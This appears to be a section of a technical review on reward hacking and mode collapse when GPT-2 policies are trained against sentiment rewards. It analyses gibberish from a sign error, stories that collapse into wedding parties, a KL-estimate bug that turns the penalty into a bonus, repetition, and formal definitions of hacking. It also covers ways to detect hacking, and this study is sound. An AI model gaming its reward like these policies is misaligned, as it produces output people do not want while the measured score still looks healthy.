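| The total, and the penalty once more | −r − β · KL | Fluent text that labellers dislike |

The second row gives gibberish because the policy's total reward now rises as it drifts from the reference model, and GPT-2's vocabulary lets it drift almost without limit. If a policy always writes one string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference model, its divergence is about 332 nats. At β = 0.15, this adds about 50 to the total reward. The learned reward has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so it hardly affects the result.

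The same thing happens in the invented example from the first section, which has a complaint (reward −2), ordinary praise (+1) and a repeated word of praise (+4). If β = 1 and only the total is reversed, the best policy always writes a single text, because mixing texts lowers the divergence without a matching gain. The complaint scores 2 plus log 2, or 2.69, and the repeated word scores −4 plus log 1,000, or 2.91, so the policy settles on the repeated word. That text has the highest sentiment of the three, which the reversed reward penalizes, so it wins only because it is rare.

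In the third row, the penalty works normally and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( −r(x, y) / β ). The weights are 3.695 for the complaint, 0.184 for ordinary praise and 0.00002 for the repeated word. The policy therefore produces the complaint 95% of the time, in wording the reference model would also produce.

One sample is enough to recognize a gibberish run. The bug could have been hard to see on a plot, because the reversed reward would have risen much as the reward does in a healthy run. Ziegler and colleagues printed no samples from the run with the bug, so readers have only their description of it.

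### Stories that turn into wedding parties

The best-known collapse in this task has no published samples. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes it by retelling a story its author heard from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on OpenAI's 2019 paper. The essay introduces the story with the words "something like this", so the account is a paraphrase of a recollection.

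According to the essay, people at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The change of subject usually made sense within the story, but in at least one case the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. Christiano said they had tested it only on prompts from a fiction dataset and, as far as he knew, OpenAI did not look into it further. The essay does not give the model size, β or divergence, or link the run to a published experiment.

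The story is plausible. A sentiment reward model probably scores weddings higher than most other happy events, because stories seldom describe wedding parties as gloomy. If weddings get the highest score after any opening, writing about them maximizes the reward for every prompt.

This policy wrote readable prose, unlike the policies trained with no penalty. A KL penalty of ordinary strength may not prevent this kind of collapse. Suppose the reference model describes a wedding party in one continuation out of 10,000. A policy that writes only those continuations, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a KL divergence from it of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. That policy would be within the 10-nat target OpenAI used in the human-label sentiment runs.

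*Mysteries of mode collapse* treats the section break as a possible example of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position from which the policy can reach more outcomes. A break does free the policy from the story so far, but the KL penalty offers a simpler explanation. In the middle of a battle scene, a direct turn to a wedding might have a probability of one in ten million under the reference model, which gives a penalty of 16.1 nats. If a section break has a probability of one in a thousand there, and a wedding story after it also has a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for the two together is only 13.8 nats. The essay predicts more section breaks when the prompt is far from any wedding, but both explanations imply this, so observing it would not decide between them.

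Most of the essay is about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer every time to questions such as "are bugs real?". The author attributed this to RLHF in the essay's original title, but soon after publication learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF, and added a correction. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, which concerns a different model, but it means the essay isn't good evidence that RLHF caused everything it describes.

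### A penalty that turned into a bonus

One failure specific to the movie-review version of the task came from the program that generates the text. Weights & Biases mentions in its log of an early run with TRL that PPO had exploited generation rules in the Transformers library, and that plots of the tokens' log probabilities helped find the problem. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of TRL's documentation, explains how this can happen.

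The program estimates the KL divergence by summing log π − log π_ref over the tokens in a response. This estimate can't be negative on average if the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution, but some generation settings break that condition. For example, a minimum length prevents the generator from choosing the end-of-text token too early, while the program still computes each token's probability as if the end-of-text token were allowed.

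Suppose the two models give these probabilities at some point in a review:

| Next token | Reference model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| End of text (forbidden here) | 0.1% | 95% |
| All other tokens together | 99.9% | 5% |

If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the generator writes exactly the same text with either model. But every token it writes now has a recorded probability about 20 times lower under the policy than under the reference model, which makes the log-ratio about −3. Over ten tokens, the estimated divergence is −30 nats. With the notebook's starting β of 0.2, the total reward is

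R = r − 0.2 · (−30) = r + 6

A clearly positive review has a logit of about 2.5. A policy that writes the same reviews as before, half of them complaints, could therefore get more reward by exploiting this error than by writing praise. However, PPO may take a while to find the error, or may never find it.

The adaptive controller would not help much. It would treat −30 nats as too little drift and lower β, but by at most 0.5% per update. After all 79 updates in the notebook, β would still be about 0.13 and the bonus about 4.

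Hugging Face gives two causes of negative KL estimates, a minimum length and top-k sampling. With top-k sampling, the policy can spread most of its probability over thousands of tokens that the generator never picks. The top k tokens then have a lower probability than under the reference model, but they still rank highest, so the generator keeps choosing them.

In the minimum-length case, Hugging Face describes the policy as giving the end-of-text token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. This seems backwards, because it would raise the recorded probability of the tokens the generator writes, which would increase the KL estimate. To push the estimate below zero, the policy has to move probability onto the forbidden end-of-text token, as in the table.

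The documentation recommends turning these rules off, with no minimum length, top-k limit or other cut-off, and the published notebook does so. Another solution is to compute the exact divergence from both full distributions, as ARENA's exercise does. For the probabilities in the table, that divergence is about +6.4 nats for a single token, so the same trick would bring the policy a large penalty.

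Later versions of TRL warn the user when the KL estimate turns negative. *Unstable PPO training*, a question on Hugging Face's forum about a different task, quotes such a warning with an estimate of −5,529.82, which at β = 0.2 would add about 1,100 to the reward. The run then crashed with invalid numbers. The user had tried several remedies without success, including setting a minimum output length, which is a known cause of negative estimates. TRL's warning lists generation settings and training hyperparameters as possible causes, and the user's report does not show which was responsible.

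Weights & Biases published no text from the early runs that went wrong, and that text may have shown little sign of the problem. In the example above, the reviews do not change at all, so someone reading the samples would conclude that training had failed to start, even though the total reward would be rising.

### Endless repetition in neighbouring experiments

The DPO paper contains the clearest case of repetition, though it comes from summarising Reddit posts, not from movie reviews. Rafailov and colleagues used unlikelihood training as a baseline and printed samples in which the resulting model repeats the word "when" endlessly. They kept the method in the movie-review comparison, so the samples don't show that it collapsed there too.

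For one preference pair, the plainest form of the unlikelihood loss is

−log π(y_w|x) + α · log π(y_l|x)

The second part of the loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of the rejected text from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰ lowers the loss by 23α, as much as cutting it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of texts that the model would never write, and the side effects on its other texts build up. DPO's weighting prevents most of this. At β = 0.1, once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 100 nats, the pair's weight is about 0.005%. It is unclear from the loss or the samples why the repeated word was "when".

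The outcome is ironic because researchers had proposed unlikelihood training as a remedy for repetition. Gwern Branwen discusses it among other remedies in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which describes running OpenAI's released code on poetry and on folk tunes written as text. Branwen hoped that a reward learned from human ratings would stop GPT-2 from repeating itself, since a reward model ought to detect the same token occurring twenty times in a row.

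The small reward model often failed to detect repetitive output. Branwen had to compile a blacklist of more than a hundred strings from bad samples so that a script could reject pieces containing them without anyone having to listen. Most are short repeated patterns, such as "(3B)(3B)(3B)(3B)(3B)" and "-ghhathan-ghhathan-ghhathan". Branwen calls many of these samples adversarial, meaning that they exploited errors in the reward model.

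In these runs, the policy wrote pieces of 256 tokens, compared with 24 in OpenAI's. Branwen also lowered the starting β from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the KL target from 6 to 25 nats, because the original settings seemed to stop the policy from exploring. The new target is still only about 0.1 nats per token, compared with 0.25 in OpenAI's code, so a loose target alone doesn't obviously explain the repetition. GPT-2 also repeats itself without any reward training, and Branwen's impression was that preference learning reduced repetition overall. The blacklist shows that the reward model missed many repetitive pieces, but not how many of them PPO had caused.

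OpenAI's rule that text without a suitable period gets a fixed reward of −1 caused a separate problem. Tunes in this notation rarely contain such a period, so every tune got the same reward, and the policy had nothing to learn from until Branwen removed the rule.

After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training and sampling, Branwen compared tuned and untuned samples blind. The tuned samples won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (Branwen reports 46%). The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference between them.

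OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts produced a collapse more like the wedding parties. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reproduces summaries from a policy that OpenAI deliberately trained too far against a reward model learned from human choices. The summaries all follow one template, down to misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise", and one ends with "at work now pls halp". Each summary still fits its post to some extent, and the essay describes the template as working impressively well for almost any request for advice.

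## What these outputs show about reward hacking

### A formal definition

Whether a failed run of this task counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal one. Write J₁(π) for the average reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

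J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the training reward and J₂ is the true goal, moving from π to π′ raises the logged reward but makes the model worse.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms can score higher on it while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning both other rooms. In this setting, a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A sentiment classifier falls far short of that condition because it leaves out grammar and relevance, which matter far more to a reader than a slightly more cheerful tone.

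In the invented example from the first section, suppose the true goal gives 1 for ordinary praise and 0 for both the complaint and the repeated word.

| Best policy at (invented example) | Average classifier score | Average under the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.34 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the classifier's score and lowers the true one, so the two rewards are hackable.

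*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different threshold. A policy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than some base policy. The training reward must also correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The paper's traffic example uses typical human driving as the base policy. With the reference model as the base policy, the policy at β = 0.5 is not hacking, because its true reward of 0.55 is still above the reference model's 0.50, but the policy at β = 0.2 is. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.99 on the reference model's own texts, because the repeated word hardly ever occurs in them, so the correlation requirement gives little protection here. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

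The 2022 definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may mix its outputs in any proportions, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Even the probability and the log odds from the same classifier are a hackable pair. Suppose one policy writes only reviews with a 75% probability of being positive, while another writes half at 99.9% and half at 45%. The first has the higher average probability, 0.75 against 0.72, but the second has the higher average log odds, 3.4 against 1.1. Since almost every pair of rewards is hackable, knowing that a pair is hackable tells us little about a particular run. We need to know whether the measured reward went up while the true goal suffered, and that requires someone to specify the true goal.

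### Sorting the recorded failures

| Failure | Measured reward | Cause | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from OpenAI's run without a penalty | Very high | The classifier misjudges text unlike its training reviews | Yes |
| Wedding parties or stock praise after every prompt | High | The reward ignores variety and relevance | Depends on the goal |
| Negative KL estimates | The total rises, even if the classifier's score does not | The program miscalculates the penalty | Yes, measured against the intended total |
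| Negative reviews from DiscoPOP at β = 0.01 | Low | Training gets stuck | No |

The gibberish is the clearest case of reward hacking. A classifier trained on product reviews gave it log odds of about 8, but no reader would call it a cheerful continuation of a story.

It is harder to say whether the wedding parties are reward hacking, because the classifier was probably right that they were positive. Each story is readable and happy, and someone who read only one might call the run a success. The formal definition can count irrelevance as hacking, since a true reward could give a low score to a wedding in the middle of a battle. But it can't count sameness, because J₁ and J₂ average the scores of individual texts, and variety is a property of the whole collection. A policy that always writes the same excellent review would have a perfect average under any such reward.

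Failed optimisation is a different problem from reward hacking, and it usually shows in the reward curve. In *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, Padula and Soemers (2024) repeated the movie-review task with three models. GPT-2 and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model improved as expected. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model did not, although it could write sensible reviews. They suspect an incompatibility between their version of the TRL library, the model's architecture and the reduced numerical precision they used to store the model. That run therefore provides no evidence about the reward. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one.

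OpenAI's sign error falls between these groups. The policy successfully optimised the reward in the code, which was the opposite of the intended one. This meets the formal definition of reward hacking, but "bug" describes it better.

Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. The exploit of the KL estimate comes closest to tampering, but the policy gained reward from an error in the code without changing the code. GPT-2 can't change the code in this task because it can only choose tokens.

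### Why some collapse is the correct optimum

It is tempting to treat every collapsed output as a training accident. Without a KL penalty, though, collapse follows from the objective in a few steps:

1. The best policy writes only top-scoring text, as the first section explained, so variety costs reward. If the best text scores 4.0 and a different good one scores 3.9, writing the second half of the time lowers the average by 0.05.
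2. If several texts tie for first place, the objective is indifferent between writing all of them and writing one.
3. Relevance counts only if it changes the score. Suppose the score is the sum of one number for the prompt and another for the continuation. The prompt's number is then the same whatever the policy writes, so the same continuation is best after every prompt.

None of these steps depends on a faulty classifier or a weak algorithm, and Korbak and colleagues note that even perfect exploration would lead to the same result. They concede that one could argue only the single best output matters for tasks such as translation. Someone who wants one positive ending for one review might also care only about the best output, but a text generator that gives everyone the same ending isn't very useful.

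In practice, training doesn't preserve variety even among outputs that earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a policy that chooses from a fixed set of options. It proves that if REINFORCE or GRPO trains this policy without a KL penalty and with small enough updates, the policy almost surely ends up always choosing the same option. On average, the updates favour options that are already more likely, so an early chance lead keeps growing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective, expected return, and describes policies narrowing to a few solutions even when others earn as much or nearly as much.

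With the penalty, the objective does reward variety. The best policy keeps two texts with equal scores in the same proportion as the reference model. But small gaps in score can still have a large effect, because the formula for the best policy divides them by β and exponentiates the result. If a text about a wedding scores half a logit above one about a family reunion, the best policy favours the wedding text by a factor of 12 relative to the reference model at β = 0.2, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.05.

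Some collapsed policies are only nearly optimal. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods that minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL( π ‖ π* ), are prone to collapse. The small loss from collapsing explains why. Suppose the best policy writes about weddings half the time and reunions the other half. A policy that writes only about weddings has a reverse KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.2, this lowers the objective by 0.2 · 0.69, or about 0.14, and noisy training may never recover such a small amount. Samples alone aren't enough to tell whether a collapsed policy is optimal or got stuck near the optimum. That requires an estimate of the best policy, such as OpenAI's from 2019.

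Padula and Soemers tried to reward variety directly. Raising an ordinary entropy bonus weakened their results, so they instead averaged the next-token probabilities over a whole batch and rewarded the entropy of that average. A policy can then give one token nearly all the probability at each position and still earn the bonus, as long as it writes different tokens in different places. This bonus did not noticeably reduce the reward, but it does not reliably prevent the kind of collapse seen in 2019. A policy that writes the same string of 24 different tokens after every prompt still has a batch entropy of log 24, or about 3.2 nats.

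### How much a KL limit allows

Suppose the reference model writes a certain text with probability p, and the policy writes it with probability q while keeping all other texts in their old proportions. The divergence is

q · log( q / p ) + ( 1 − q ) · log( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

For a text that the reference model writes one time in a thousand, q = 0.9 gives 0.9 · 6.80 − 0.1 · 2.30, or about 5.9 nats. A policy can therefore put about 90% of its output on that one text and stay within the notebook's target of 6 nats. The table gives the largest possible share for rarer texts and other limits.

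| Probability under the reference model | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 6 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 72% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 48% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 6% | 32% | 52% |

The same figures hold for a family of texts, such as all the stories that end at a wedding party.

These are upper limits, and a policy will approach them only if doing so earns enough extra reward. But 6 nats is far more than the task needs. If 37% of the starting model's reviews are positive, as in the earlier calculation for Ahsan's model, making nearly all of them positive takes about 0.9 nats. The policy can use the other 5 to favour wording that the classifier overrates. An adaptive controller makes this more likely because it steers the policy towards the target. A limit of about 1 nat would suit this task much better, though in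 a project with a less familiar reward nobody would know the right figure in advance.

### Does the penalty cure the problem?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the most optimistic view. It proves that the penalised objective has exactly one best policy, and that this policy gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse, which is true only in a narrow sense. In the invented example at β = 0.2, every text has a nonzero probability, but the repeated word still makes up 99.98% of the output.

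Korbak and colleagues have a better argument for crediting the penalty with the success of RLHF. They note that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that match a target distribution work well without any reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to expect more variety with the penalty than without it. It is a weaker reason to expect less reward hacking, because the target distribution includes the reward along with its mistakes.

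*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, on planning problems, the model's diversity keeps falling without the penalty. With the penalty, the model retains some diversity but loses accuracy in training, and a weak starting model may learn too little. The RL4LMs runs on movie reviews fit this pattern, since the penalty kept the text coherent and varied but also held the sentiment score down.

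How well the penalty limits the effect of errors in the reward also depends on how common large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), the best policies can do arbitrarily well on the true goal as the penalty is relaxed. If large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while doing no better on the true goal than the original model.

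Suppose a policy devotes 1% of its output to texts that the classifier overrates by 10,000 units, which adds 100 to the average reward. If the chance of an error of at least t falls as 1/t² (a heavy tail), such texts have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model, and the change adds only 0.13 nats to the KL divergence. If the chance falls as e⁻ᵗ (a light tail), the same change adds about 100 nats. The KL penalty would therefore prevent the change in the light-tailed case but have little effect in the heavy-tailed one. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

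The movie-review task is even safer when the reward is the probability of "positive", which can't exceed 1. The best policy then makes any text or family of texts at most e^(1/β) times as probable as it was before training. At β = 0.2 that factor is 148, so a string with a probability of one in a million stays below one in 6,700. At β = 0.05, the default in TRL's current trainer, the factor is about 485 million, so the limit offers very little protection. There is no such fixed limit when the reward is the logit.

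This evidence suggests that the KL penalty limits reward hacking but does not remove it. When β is large relative to the classifier's errors, the remaining reward hacking may be too rare to notice, so the problem can appear solved. Lowering β makes it noticeable again, even with the same classifier.

### One classifier in two roles

Most versions of the task use the same classifier as both the training reward and the ground truth. J₁ and J₂ are then equal for every policy, so no two policies can satisfy the definition of reward hacking. Even the gibberish from 2019 would count as an excellent result. A rising score in such an experiment is evidence only about optimisation.

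When Padula and Soemers removed the KL penalty, the reward rose faster and ended higher. They could not rule out that the language had got worse, because the reward does not measure style or grammar.

Several checks can reveal what the score can't:

- **Human comparison.** This is how OpenAI found that labellers preferred the human-trained model to the classifier-trained one 77% of the time. People notice gibberish and changes of subject at once. They can miss sameness if they see one text per model, since a wedding story might win every comparison it appears in, so judges should also see several outputs from one model together.
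- **A second classifier.** RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the general method. Researchers train the policy against one preference model, score its texts with that model and another, and plot both scores against the square root of the KL divergence. If the first score keeps rising while the second levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting the first model. Two classifiers trained on similar reviews may share their mistakes, however, and neither is likely to object to irrelevant praise.
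- **Fluency and diversity measures.** These catch repetition and stock phrases, provided that researchers use both, since a very repetitive text can have low perplexity.
- **A learned reward model, checked against the classifier.** The policy trains on a reward model learned from the classifier's preferences, and the classifier serves only as the true goal. J₁ and J₂ are then different, and researchers can measure hacking without any human labels.

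The last design suits the task best, and Ziegler and colleagues already used it in their mock sentiment task. With enough simulated choices, their policies scored almost as well on the real classifier as a policy trained directly on that classifier, so they can't have hacked the learned rewards much. Using fewer choices or a looser KL target would make the test harder.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same design outside the sentiment task, with a public reward model as the true goal and smaller models trained on its preferences. It also includes a synthetic version in which the training reward equals the true reward except at the very top of the scale, where it is deliberately wrong. Both versions would be easy to copy with a sentiment classifier, but the design can't detect the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier overrates weddings and the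 learned model copies that preference, both scores rise when the outputs mention weddings.

### What sentiment-trained models learned

Another approach is to look inside the trained model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train three small models, two Pythia models and GPT-Neo, to continue openings from IMDb reviews. The reward was based on VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the ratings of the words in a text, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and +10. Without this limit, they report, PPO training collapsed. The reward is also very easy to exploit. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, so a text that only repeats it seventeen times gets the maximum.

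The researchers tested whether the trained models' internal activity reflected these ratings. They took the five layers that training had changed most, compressed the layers' activity into a sparser set of features, and fitted a regression (a probe) to estimate each word's rating from those features. To do this, they compared sentences that differed in a single word, such as "That movie was great" and "That movie was okay".

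| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76% | 84% |

The rank correlation for Pythia-160m is tiny, though Marks and colleagues call the result strongly significant. A correlation of 0.093 means that the probe puts about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes are much better at predicting whether a word's rating is positive or negative. One exception is "precious", which is rated 2.7 but for which GPT-Neo's probe predicts −0.81.

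These errors could come from the policy or from the probe. The probe was less accurate on words that the trained model seldom writes, as expected if a policy learns about the reward only from its own samples. But the models must have encoded "dreadful" as negative long before PPO, so the correct signs may reflect ordinary knowledge of English. The baseline does not rule this out, because it is a regression with random weights rather than the same language model before reward training. Switching off features that GPT-4 had linked to the sentiment task lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but left it at 1.43 for GPT-Neo. So for at least one model, the method found little that the policy needed.

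Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain why a trained model writes as it does. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied it to Pythia models trained to avoid toxic language. They paired texts from the trained model with texts from the original and fitted a reward that scores the trained model's text higher by a margin. The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter one.

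The choice of pairs may explain much of this result. In the paper's small demonstration, the researchers used the trained model's non-toxic outputs and the original model's toxic ones, so the selection alone could be enough to produce a reward that tracks toxicity. For the same reason, the method might miss a trick the policy had learned. A sentiment version would need to use all of the policy's outputs, including the odd ones. Whatever pairs are chosen, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A collapsed policy is especially uninformative because it shows which text won but not how the reward ranks the others.

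Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also try to repair the reward they recover. Their program learns a score that picks out the trained model's response from among several by the original model. It then splits the score into features, flags those that are unusually high in known examples of hacking, and retrains the model with those features removed or penalised. The recovered scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher, and the researchers report less hacking with at most a 3% loss in other abilities.

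They tested three kinds of hacking: over-optimisation of a synthetic reward, padding answers to make them longer, and refusing harmless requests. They did not test the sentiment task. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did use that task, with two separate scores. One came from a small tuned model that guided a larger one as it wrote, and the other came from a different reward that judged the finished text. The paper aimed to raise the final score, not to test a defence against hacking.

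Movie reviews would be a useful further test for *IR³*, because researchers could easily check the recovered reward against the known classifier. The method would still need starting examples of hacked text. Researchers could use it to search for more strings like OpenAI's gibberish, but someone would have to notice a pattern such as every story ending at a wedding before the method could be used to search for more cases of it.
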